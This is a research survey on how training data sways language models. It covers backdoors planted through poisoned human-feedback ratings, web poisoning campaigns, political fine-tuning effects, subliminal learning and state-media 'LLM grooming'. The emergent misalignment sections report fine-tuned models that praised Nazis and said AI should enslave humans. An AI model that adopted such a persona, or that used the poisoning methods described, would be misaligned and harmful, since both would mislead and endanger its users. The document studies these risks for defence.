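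| Model size (weights) | Share of corpus planted | Planted tokens, approx. | Shift after pretraining | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

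After pretraining, the shift follows the amount of planted text more closely than its share of the training data. The small model at 0.1% and the large one at 0.01% shifted by almost the same amount. This may be because the test questions closely resembled the planted ones. Questions such as whether Citroën or Renault is better on rough roads rarely appear on ordinary pages, so the planted text had little competition, and the preference behaved rather like a trigger. Larger models may also learn more from each example. The results are averages over only three pairs of companies, so small differences in the table mean little.

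Post-training removed most of the shift in the larger models. In the largest, planting a hundred times as much text barely changed the shift that remained. This is the best available evidence against a few comments being able to make a commercial assistant promote one company. But Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences and false beliefs persisted in models of up to 7 billion weights. The two teams used different post-training data, and Zhang and colleagues added preference training and tested far more comparisons. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

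If competition from ordinary text does protect models, it protects them less on topics that few independent pages discuss, such as a small town's mayor or a minor medical supplement, than on widely discussed ones like Boeing. Graf and colleagues warn that languages with little text online may also be more exposed, since an attacker could supply a larger share of the training text in them. State propaganda networks, which a later section covers, can publish far more than any lone commenter could.

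### Poisoned ratings

Outsiders can also corrupt human feedback, because developers often hire contractors to compare answers and may collect ratings from users. In one common method, developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer a person would prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest rater can therefore influence the assistant only indirectly, by corrupting the reward model.

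In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned part of a public set of about 42,500 comparisons in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. They added a trigger to some of the prompts and reversed the choices for those prompts. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from about 75% to 44%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed the same, so a routine check would not have revealed the poisoning.

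The assistant was much harder to corrupt. In models of both 7 billion and 13 billion weights, the backdoor took hold only when about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were poisoned. A backdoor limited to a single harmful topic needed 3%. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the method tolerates bad ratings because it already has to cope with frequent disagreement among honest raters. They also assumed, in the attacker's favor, that nobody checks the ratings and that both stages of training use the same prompts.

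In this experiment, the share of poisoned data seemed to matter more than the number of poisoned prompts. The researchers ran reinforcement learning twice over data with 3% poison, so that the assistant met more poisoned prompts in total than in a single pass at 5%. The backdoor appeared but was weaker than at 5%. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for pretraining and example answers, where the number mattered more. This may be because example answers show the assistant the bad behaviour directly, while in reinforcement learning it has to produce the behaviour itself before the reward model can encourage it. A later attack called Phantom Transfer, discussed under filtering, also depends on the share of poison.

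This work is from 2023 and used models that are small by today's standards. Many developers now have AI systems do some of the rating, which gives dishonest contractors fewer chances to corrupt the ratings but makes the rating model a target.

### Raters who exaggerate

A rater can distort a model without planting a backdoor, by overstating an opinion. Someone who mildly prefers conservative answers, for example, might rate every liberal answer as terrible to pull the average further their way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem mathematically, with methods that economists use to analyse voting and auctions.

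In one formal analysis, k raters each have a true view of how good every possible outcome is. The developer wants the model whose behaviour gives the raters the highest average satisfaction, but sees only the ratings they choose to submit. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others submit. The two existing methods examined both fail this test. For one of them, a single strategic rater can provably make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group in the worst case. In the example given, a rater who disagrees with everyone else does this by exaggerating about a feature that nobody cares about.

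Making the method strategyproof can greatly reduce raters' average satisfaction. The main theorem is that, with k raters, any strategyproof method will in some situations achieve at most 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best model would give, which is a tenth for ten raters. Collecting more ratings from each person doesn't help.

The proof treats the training method as an election in which the raters vote on how the model should behave. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter satisfies only one person in k when everyone else wants something different, and a choice between two options works badly when nobody likes either of them.

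The theorem concerns the worst case, and Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a partial solution for better-behaved situations. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median instead of the average. If nine raters want a score near 5 and a tenth demands 1,000, the average exceeds 100 while the median stays near 5. The method also uses pessimistic estimates for whatever the limited ratings leave uncertain. Under their assumptions, the benefit of lying shrinks towards zero as each rater supplies more comparisons. As the number of raters also grows, the resulting model approaches the best possible one.

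Those assumptions are strong. A rater's satisfaction has to be a weighted sum of known features of the answers, and the developer has to be able to adjust each feature independently. But in a real assistant, making answers more cautious usually makes them less direct. The guarantee also covers only one rater acting alone. A coordinated group that made up more than half of the raters could move the median anywhere, and even a smaller group could shift it somewhat if honest raters' opinions varied widely.

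The method also can't detect whether the raters represent the public. It assumes they do and is designed only to elicit honest answers from them. If a contractor recruits mostly from one political group, the model will lean that group's way even if every rating is sincere, as Liu and colleagues' experiments with partisan majorities showed.

### Campaigns to poison AI

Some opponents of AI encourage the public to poison training data. Poison Fountain, an anonymous project that began in January 2026, asks website owners to pass faulty material to the crawlers that collect text for AI companies. Site owners control their own pages, so unlike a lone commenter, they don't need a comment section or a moderator's approval. Many participants can also spread the work across many sites.

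It is unclear whether any of this has changed a commercial model. Faulty material meant to make models worse in general, without a trigger, has to outweigh an enormous amount of correct text on the same subjects, so the finding about 250 documents is little guide to whether such material would work. Developers can also learn what to look for from a public appeal. Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers have to commit to their material before developers inspect the data and test the trained model.

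An outsider would also struggle to tell whether such a campaign had worked, since developers rarely publish their training data and a model can write faulty code for many other reasons. Carlini and colleagues' search for earlier attacks shows what better evidence would look like. They compared old and new copies of two image datasets, looking for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

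## How narrow or extremist training text changes a model's wider values

Fine-tuning means giving a finished model further training on a small, specialised dataset. Experiments have repeatedly found that fine-tuning a model on one doctrine can also change its answers on subjects outside that doctrine, in one case after only 50 examples. It is less clear how deep the change goes, or whether an outside group could cause it in a model that millions of people use.

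### Political text in ordinary training data

Most training text isn't political. Ceron and colleagues classed an average of 5.4% of pretraining documents and 2.5% of post-training documents as leaning left or right. Left-leaning documents more often covered minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones more often covered taxation, Christianity and gun laws.

The post-training data for OLMo 3, a fully open model, had less political material than its pretraining data but was more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in the example answers, compared with 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining corpus. But the model already leaned the same way before it was trained on those answers. The correlation between its stances and those in its data was about 0.92 after pretraining and 0.96 after training on the example answers.

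These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only eight policy issues per model. For Pythia, an older model, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant. Correlation also can't show that the data caused the stances. Testing that requires changing the data and training again. Fine-tuning experiments do this, but with far more concentrated political material than the web contains.

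### Partisan and extremist chatbots

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, within a day of launch because users had got it to post racist messages. Some of these were sentences that users had asked Tay to repeat. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on about three years of posts from 4chan's far-right politics board. The resulting model, GPT-4chan, posted thousands of messages there in the same abusive style. Gab, a social network with many far-right users, launched chatbots in 2024 that it steered with hidden instructions, a simpler method than fine-tuning. Some of these instructions told the chatbots to deny the Holocaust.

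These cases show that a willing operator can easily make an extremist chatbot, but not what a little partisan material would do to a general assistant. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) used a set of 5,000 examples that included up to 100 answers hostile to Joe Biden, written in the style of a Fox News personality. After training on this set, GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached near-maximum bias scores. Among 24 open models, larger ones generally learned planted behaviours faster, although the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. The bias test covered only Biden, so it measured how well the models learned the slant, not how far it spread to other subjects.

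### How a political lean spreads between topics

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on partisan answers about one topic shifts its answers on others. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 such answers about a single topic, after removing questions that touched on any of the five other topics they planned to test. The models' answers on most of the other topics shifted in the same political direction. GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. For Llama, 100 examples about gender were enough to shift its answers on economics and race, and 1,000 still had a substantial effect when mixed with 52,000 ordinary examples.

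The method probably exaggerated the shifts. GPT-4 both wrote the partisan answers and judged the results, though human annotators and other models largely agreed with its judgements. The study's prompt for generating answers also included a request for a distinct political position, which few ordinary users make.

Later experiments used milder material. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of answers. These answers were mostly measured in tone and factually defensible, and all of them passed OpenAI's moderation checks. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, on a left–right scale of length 1.

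| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Free-market economics | 200 | 0.19 to the right |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.17 to the left |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.14 to the right |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.13 to the left |
| Workplace advice stressing systemic causes | 50 | 0.15 to the left |

Even fine-tuning on a preference for country music moved the model's politics to the right, while its answers about matters such as jigsaw puzzles barely changed. Putting five of the economics examples in the prompt, without training, moved its answers on economics nearly as far as fine-tuning did. The prompt examples moved its answers on other subjects much less, so most of the wider shift came from the training.

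The models probably had not adopted a coherent outlook. Those trained on right-leaning economics also chose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" more often in questions about physical directions (54% of the time, up from 47% before training), which looks more like word association than a political outlook. The free-market model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts probing hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts probing hard-left views. A right-wing outlook would not explain the rise on hard-left prompts, so part of the change may be a general loss of caution.

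The effect was also smaller in Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion weights, which moved by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning model still differed significantly from the original on only two of ten subjects.

Fine-tuning a model on one political topic can shift its stance on others, possibly because the model handles many topics with some of the same internal parts. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies neurons that affect a model's stance on many topics and others that affect only one. Freezing the neurons that affect many topics during fine-tuning reduced the shift on other topics without making the models less useful.

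All of these political studies scored what models wrote, and none gave a model a task, such as allocating a budget, in which it could act on its new politics. They are therefore good evidence that the models' answers changed and some evidence that their beliefs did, but they provide little evidence about values in the sense used earlier.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas, an effect that Betley, Tan and colleagues named emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that hackers could exploit. The examples didn't mention the flaws and had nothing to do with politics or violence. The resulting model sometimes recommended electrocution as a cure for boredom, praised Nazis and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

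Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team chose the eight questions behind the 20% figure after seeing the results, because those questions showed interesting behaviour. The 5.9% figure is therefore a better guide to how often the model gives misaligned answers.

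Betley and colleagues also trained models on altered versions of the data to find the cause. The table combines accounts from Quanta Magazine and from The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

| Fine-tuning data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | Misaligned |
| The same requests, answered with secure code | Normal |
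| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it for teaching purposes | Normal |
| Only 500 different examples of insecure code | Little misalignment |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears | Misaligned only when the trigger appears |
| Compliance with harmful requests (a "jailbroken" model) | Far fewer malicious answers, though it refuses harmful requests less often |
| Lists of numbers such as 666 and 1488 | Misaligned |

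The teaching version is the most informative because the code is the same and only the request differs. Giving someone flawed code without warning them is a kind of betrayal, and the model seems to have learned something about the sort of character who would do it. The code's apparent author also matters, since base models trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 58% when the format presented the code as an assistant's work and about 6% when it presented the code as another user's.

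### Personas inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for that character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, then strengthened or weakened each one to see the effect.

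"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" examines features, or patterns of internal activity, in GPT-4o models that became misaligned after fine-tuning. The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the paper calls it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. A base model can imitate many characters, and the paper suggests that strengthening a malicious one is an easy way to fit examples of bad advice, but also brings out that character's other habits.

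In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. In the largest model, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. They then searched a million web pages for the text that activated such features most, which included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

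Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably misalign the models, even after the researchers tidied the text and paired each page with a suitable question. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote on the same themes produced a rate of up to 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random pages gave 4.0% in the same model. Both the subject matter and the form of the text therefore contributed, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer structure from that of the machine-written phrasing. The result also suggests that adding many extremist essays to fine-tuning data may damage a model's coherence more than it changes its outlook. The team could not afford to test the same pages in pretraining.

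An Alignment Forum post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, argues that fine-tuning only broke the controls added in post-training, so the model went back to predicting whatever the web might contain rather than gaining a new character. Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-aligned models deteriorated more, which fits this view. But insecure code also misaligned base models, which have no such controls to lose, and Wang and colleagues found strong misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Lost controls may explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

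### When it fails and how far it can be reversed

Emergent misalignment is less universal than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. Smaller models can become misaligned when trained on other data, though. Vetter and colleagues trained models of 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice and found misalignment rates of 17% to 35%.

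In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the models usually learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. To know when to stop, developers need to test for misalignment during training.

In Wang and colleagues' tests with 6,000 training examples, misalignment did not appear until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active at only 5% bad data, when ordinary tests still detected no misalignment, so monitoring it could give developers an early warning. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on only about 120 examples of secure code returned it to normal, and a similar number of correct health answers nearly did.

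Such quick repairs need careful checking. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to cure misaligned models, but much of the apparent cure came from a difference in answer length between the good and bad data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three remedies lowered the rate of misalignment but left some that appeared only in certain contexts. Good pretraining text doesn't make a model immune either. The same paper notes that narrow fine-tuning misaligned all four of the models that Tice and colleagues had pretrained on different material, including the best-behaved one.

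A single misalignment score also may not show which behaviours have changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had worsened. Someone checking for extremist influence would need to measure discrimination and hostility directly.

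### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from data unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They threw out anything that wasn't in a strict number format and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. That copy then chose owls as its favourite animal far more often, by 48 percentage points according to a later paper. Misalignment passed on in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither AI classifiers nor the researchers themselves could reliably detect the trait in the data.

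The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano influenced another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. A simplified version measures the gap between the two models' outputs by its square. Let d be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J describe how outputs on the training inputs change as the weights change. The outputs then differ by about Jd. A small training step of size η, which makes the student imitate the teacher, changes the student's weights by

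s = η JᵀJd

The overlap between this step and the direction of the teacher is

d · s = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

Since a square can't be negative, the training step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. Training on lists of numbers can therefore move the student towards a teacher that prefers owls. If the two models started from unrelated weights, d is large and the approximation fails. The theorem covers only one small step, so it doesn't predict how much of a trait a real student will acquire.

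In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether ordinary prose can carry traits too. They told teacher models to love a particular animal and had them paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. Another model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed any that hinted at the animal. Training on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases raised the student model's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points and for eagles by 11, compared with training on a neutral model's paraphrases. The gains were almost the same (18 and 13 points) when the sentences insulted dolphins or eagles.

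The effect varied by animal. Preferences for elephants and wolves rose by less than three points each, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. The study tested only animal preferences in GPT-4.1 nano, so it is not known whether a political outlook would pass through paraphrases as easily. Gisler and colleagues mention another study in which traits did pass between different base models, but the text in that study still contained associations with the trait. Phantom Transfer, the attack discussed under filtering, exploits a related effect.

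These findings matter because developers often train models on text written by other models. Developers can't make sure this text is safe just by reading it. They also need to know which model wrote it, test that model for unwanted traits, and, where possible, use one with a different base model from the model being trained. The risk is greatest when a company trains one version of a model on another version's answers. It is smaller when a model rewrites web pages to train a new model from scratch, because the two share no weights. Openly biased text can still pass its bias between any two models. Because of emergent misalignment, a batch of subtly wrong AI-written answers can also affect a model's behavior on subjects the answers don't cover.

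### Could an extremist group capture a widely used model?

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers controlled the fine-tuning data. An extremist group would first have to gain that control, and its access would limit what it could change.

| Access | What the group could change | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing on the web | A little of the pretraining text | Filters, competing text and post-training |
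| A commercial fine-tuning service | Its own copy of the model | The provider's checks; other customers keep the original |
| A downloaded open model | Its own chatbot | It has to attract users |
| Work for a data contractor, or contributions to a public dataset | Some example answers or ratings | Review, dilution, later training and tests before release |
| A senior technical job at the developer | Potentially the whole model | Colleagues, access controls and tests before release |

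The easiest way for a group to try to influence a model is to publish on the web, but the experiments on political fine-tuning provide little evidence about whether this works. They used concentrated sets of model-written answers in an assistant's voice, usually as the last stage of training. A group's website would be a tiny part of the pretraining data, and later training could remove most of its effect, as it did in Graf and colleagues' largest models. Vetter and colleagues also found that human-written pages were much less effective than model-written answers.

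A group working for a contractor would come closer to the conditions of these experiments. Chen and colleagues tested shares as small as about 2% of the examples. In a post-training set of 2.15 million conversations, the size Tice and colleagues used, that would be 43,000 slanted answers. A smaller share might work, since some kinds of poisoning depend more on the number of examples than on their share, but nobody has shown this for political outlook at that scale. Later training could also undo the effect, as it did when Liu and colleagues trained partisan models on a roughly even mix of example answers.

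The breadth of the change would also help to expose it. Testers or users would soon notice a model that gives malicious answers to 5.9% of a varied set of questions, or about one in 17. Developers' political tests are designed to find a general shift to the left or right. A group could avoid detection with a narrower slant or a trigger, but would then have less influence over what most users read. Grok's extremist posts in 2025, the best-known from a widely used assistant, followed changes by its own developer.

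Smaller developers who build on free models of uncertain origin are more exposed. They may start from weights that someone has already slanted, or train on a slanted model's answers, and many lack the staff to run the tests a large company would. If their own model shares a base with the slanted one, even answers that look harmless could pass on the slant.

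## State media and propaganda in what models learn and read

A government can influence a language model without access to the company that builds it. If it controls its country's newspapers and broadcasters, its account of events fills part of the web, and crawlers collect that text. It can also publish text in bulk so that models will learn or retrieve it, a practice known as LLM grooming. There is good evidence that controlled media already affect models' answers, even if nobody planned it, and that some propagandists are trying to plant claims in chatbots. There is much less evidence that these attempts succeed.

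### State-scripted news in training data

*State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, which Nature published in May 2026, is the most thorough study. Five of its six linked parts are about China. The team began with two collections of text that the Chinese state had written or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that they could trace to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping. They then searched for the same wording in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus drawn from Common Crawl.

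Two documents counted as a match if their overlap in five-word sequences scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical text). Two articles with 500 distinct sequences each would need to share 100 of them, which is hard to explain except by copying.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The rate was similar for documents that mentioned football or the weather. For documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, it ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the wording.

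Waight and colleagues found that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That comparison is a little unfair, because the matches include copied wording anywhere on the web, while the Wikipedia count includes only pages on its own site. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the team tested their models for memorised text. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially typical of the state material, gave each model the first half, and checked whether it produced something close to the second. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The team estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, so the matches probably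 came from wording in the training data rather than from official slogans being easy to guess. That wording may have come from sites that had copied the state material.

### From training text to answers

A model can memorize a slogan without its answers reflecting it, so Waight and colleagues tested whether state text changes a model's answers. They continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion weights whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one version on government-scripted news, one on other state-controlled news about similar subjects, and one on ordinary Chinese web pages, then gave all the versions the same post-training in English. They used GPT-4o to compare the versions' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model without the extra pretraining.

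After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese, where 50% would mean no change. Unscripted news and web pages also raised the rate, but by less. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news described the system as a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country.

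The experiment probably overstates what happens in a commercial model. The state text came at the end of pretraining, and models tend to retain recent material best. Llama 2's training data also included little other Chinese text to offset it. Waight and colleagues therefore present the result as a plausible mechanism, and they repeated it with the newer Llama 3.1.

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It spread to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, which both share some written characters with Chinese, and it reached English. This suggested a test for commercial models, since a model influenced by Chinese state media should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English.

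The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each came from. The assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the Chinese prompts weren't just making answers more positive in general. With AI models as judges, the figures for questions about China were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's more capable model had the higher figure.

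The gap also appeared on real users' questions, which the team took from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In the ChatGPT collection, half of the political requests in Chinese were for help writing things such as school essays and work documents, and only 30% were for information or opinions. A slant could therefore reach readers who never used the chatbot, in text under a person's name.

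Chinese writers may write more favorably about China than English-language writers do even without state control, so a comparison of the two languages can't separate that difference from the effect of propaganda. The Llama experiment helps because scripted news had more effect than unscripted news about similar events, but it used much smaller models.

In the last part of the study, Waight and colleagues looked beyond China to 37 countries, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Hungary and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four commercial models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, leaders and institutions, in both English and the national language. The less free a country's press, the more the models tended to give answers more favorable to its government in the national language than in English. The pattern held when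 the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for the comparison. It did not appear in questions about the United States and China, which they included as a check.

This is a correlation, and part of it may come from the countries with a free press. Competing newspapers print a lot of bad news about their own governments, and a model that learns from them may become more critical of the government in that language. The difference between Norwegian and Turkmen would then come partly from Norwegian journalism and partly from Turkmen propaganda. State control would still matter, because it keeps such criticism out of the press.

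The study reports two main limits. First, its collections cover only some of what the Chinese state writes and almost none of its indirect influence, so 1.64% is probably too low. Second, nobody outside the company that built a commercial model can compare it with a copy that never saw state media. The main tests also used models from 2023 and 2024, although the team repeated three of the six parts on the newest models at the time of publication. A developer could close the gap between languages by internally translating every question into English, but this would hide the influence without removing it.

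Honest text can influence models in much the same way as propaganda. In a smaller test, Waight and colleagues found signs of this with official vaccination schedules. They expect the strongest effects from institutions that publish a lot, use consistent wording, and write in a language with little other text online. They also believe state media's influence on models has so far been unintentional. If so, the result is closer to bias than to ideological capture. A developer's own choices can have a larger effect. When DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and GPT-4o answered the same questions in Chinese, DeepSeek's answer was the more pro-China one 99% of the time.

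### Who supplies the text in small languages

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted state media across many more languages. It extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open training corpora. Its definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so it also labelled each outlet as independent or controlled, using the State Media Monitor database.

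Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025, while state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages. These figures imply that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%, and independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers asking crawlers not to collect their pages, which independent outlets did far more often. Public broadcasters that try to protect their work from AI companies this way may leave government-controlled outlets as the main source of state media in training data.

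The researchers applied the database's 2025 labels to every year, although the database had just moved the US agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

State media make up a much larger share of the text in some small languages. The last column multiplies the other two.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
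|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

In Khmer or Serbian, one or a few governments supply a noticeable part of everything a model can learn, and probably a much larger part of what it can learn about politics. A high share of state media can also be harmless, as it probably is in Nynorsk, where all of it comes from independent broadcasters. In Uyghur, a page classified as state-controlled may not be Chinese, because the database also classifies the American stations that way.

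For Chinese, the share is only 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two figures are compatible because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied wording wherever it appeared. If only 12% of the copies were on government or news sites, those copies would make up about 0.2% of the corpus. State wording may also be several times more common in the languages in the table than the share of pages suggests.

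### The Pravda network

State media can reach AI models without anyone intending it to. The best-known case of alleged intent is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It is separate from the older site Pravda.ru. The French government agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

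The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of its English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the site of the Russian state broadcaster RT. The nonprofit concluded that the intended audience was probably software, and called the tactic LLM grooming. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, gave the idea some support in January 2025 when he told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

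That remark shows ambition, but it isn't an instruction to the people who run the network. Contractors may have other reasons to publish millions of unread pages, such as showing their sponsors a large output, since Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) reported that the tactic was working. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, such as that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22%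 did neither. Fifty-six responses linked to false stories on the network's sites.

The 33% headline figure combines neutral and leading questions with hostile requests for misinformation, which account for much of it. *Fact check* (Walter and Muros, 2025), an article for the German broadcaster DW, reports unpublished NewsGuard data showing that neutral and leading questions produced wrong answers in about 16% of cases. If that means 16% of the answers to those questions, the hostile requests must have produced wrong answers about 69% of the time. If it means 16% of all 450 responses, they did so about 53% of the time.

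### Grooming or gaps in coverage

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tried to check this result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On one day in April 2025, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts, running each prompt four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three covered well-known false claims, and five closely followed very specific stories on the network's sites. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited the network. Only four cited the network to support the false claim.

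Gemini gave 14 of the 21 responses that supported false claims, but Copilot made nearly all the citations to the network. Almost all the citations followed narrow questions on subjects that the mainstream press had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have turned up across all kinds of questions. They prefer the explanation that the chatbots encountered data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable information and so returns whatever exists.

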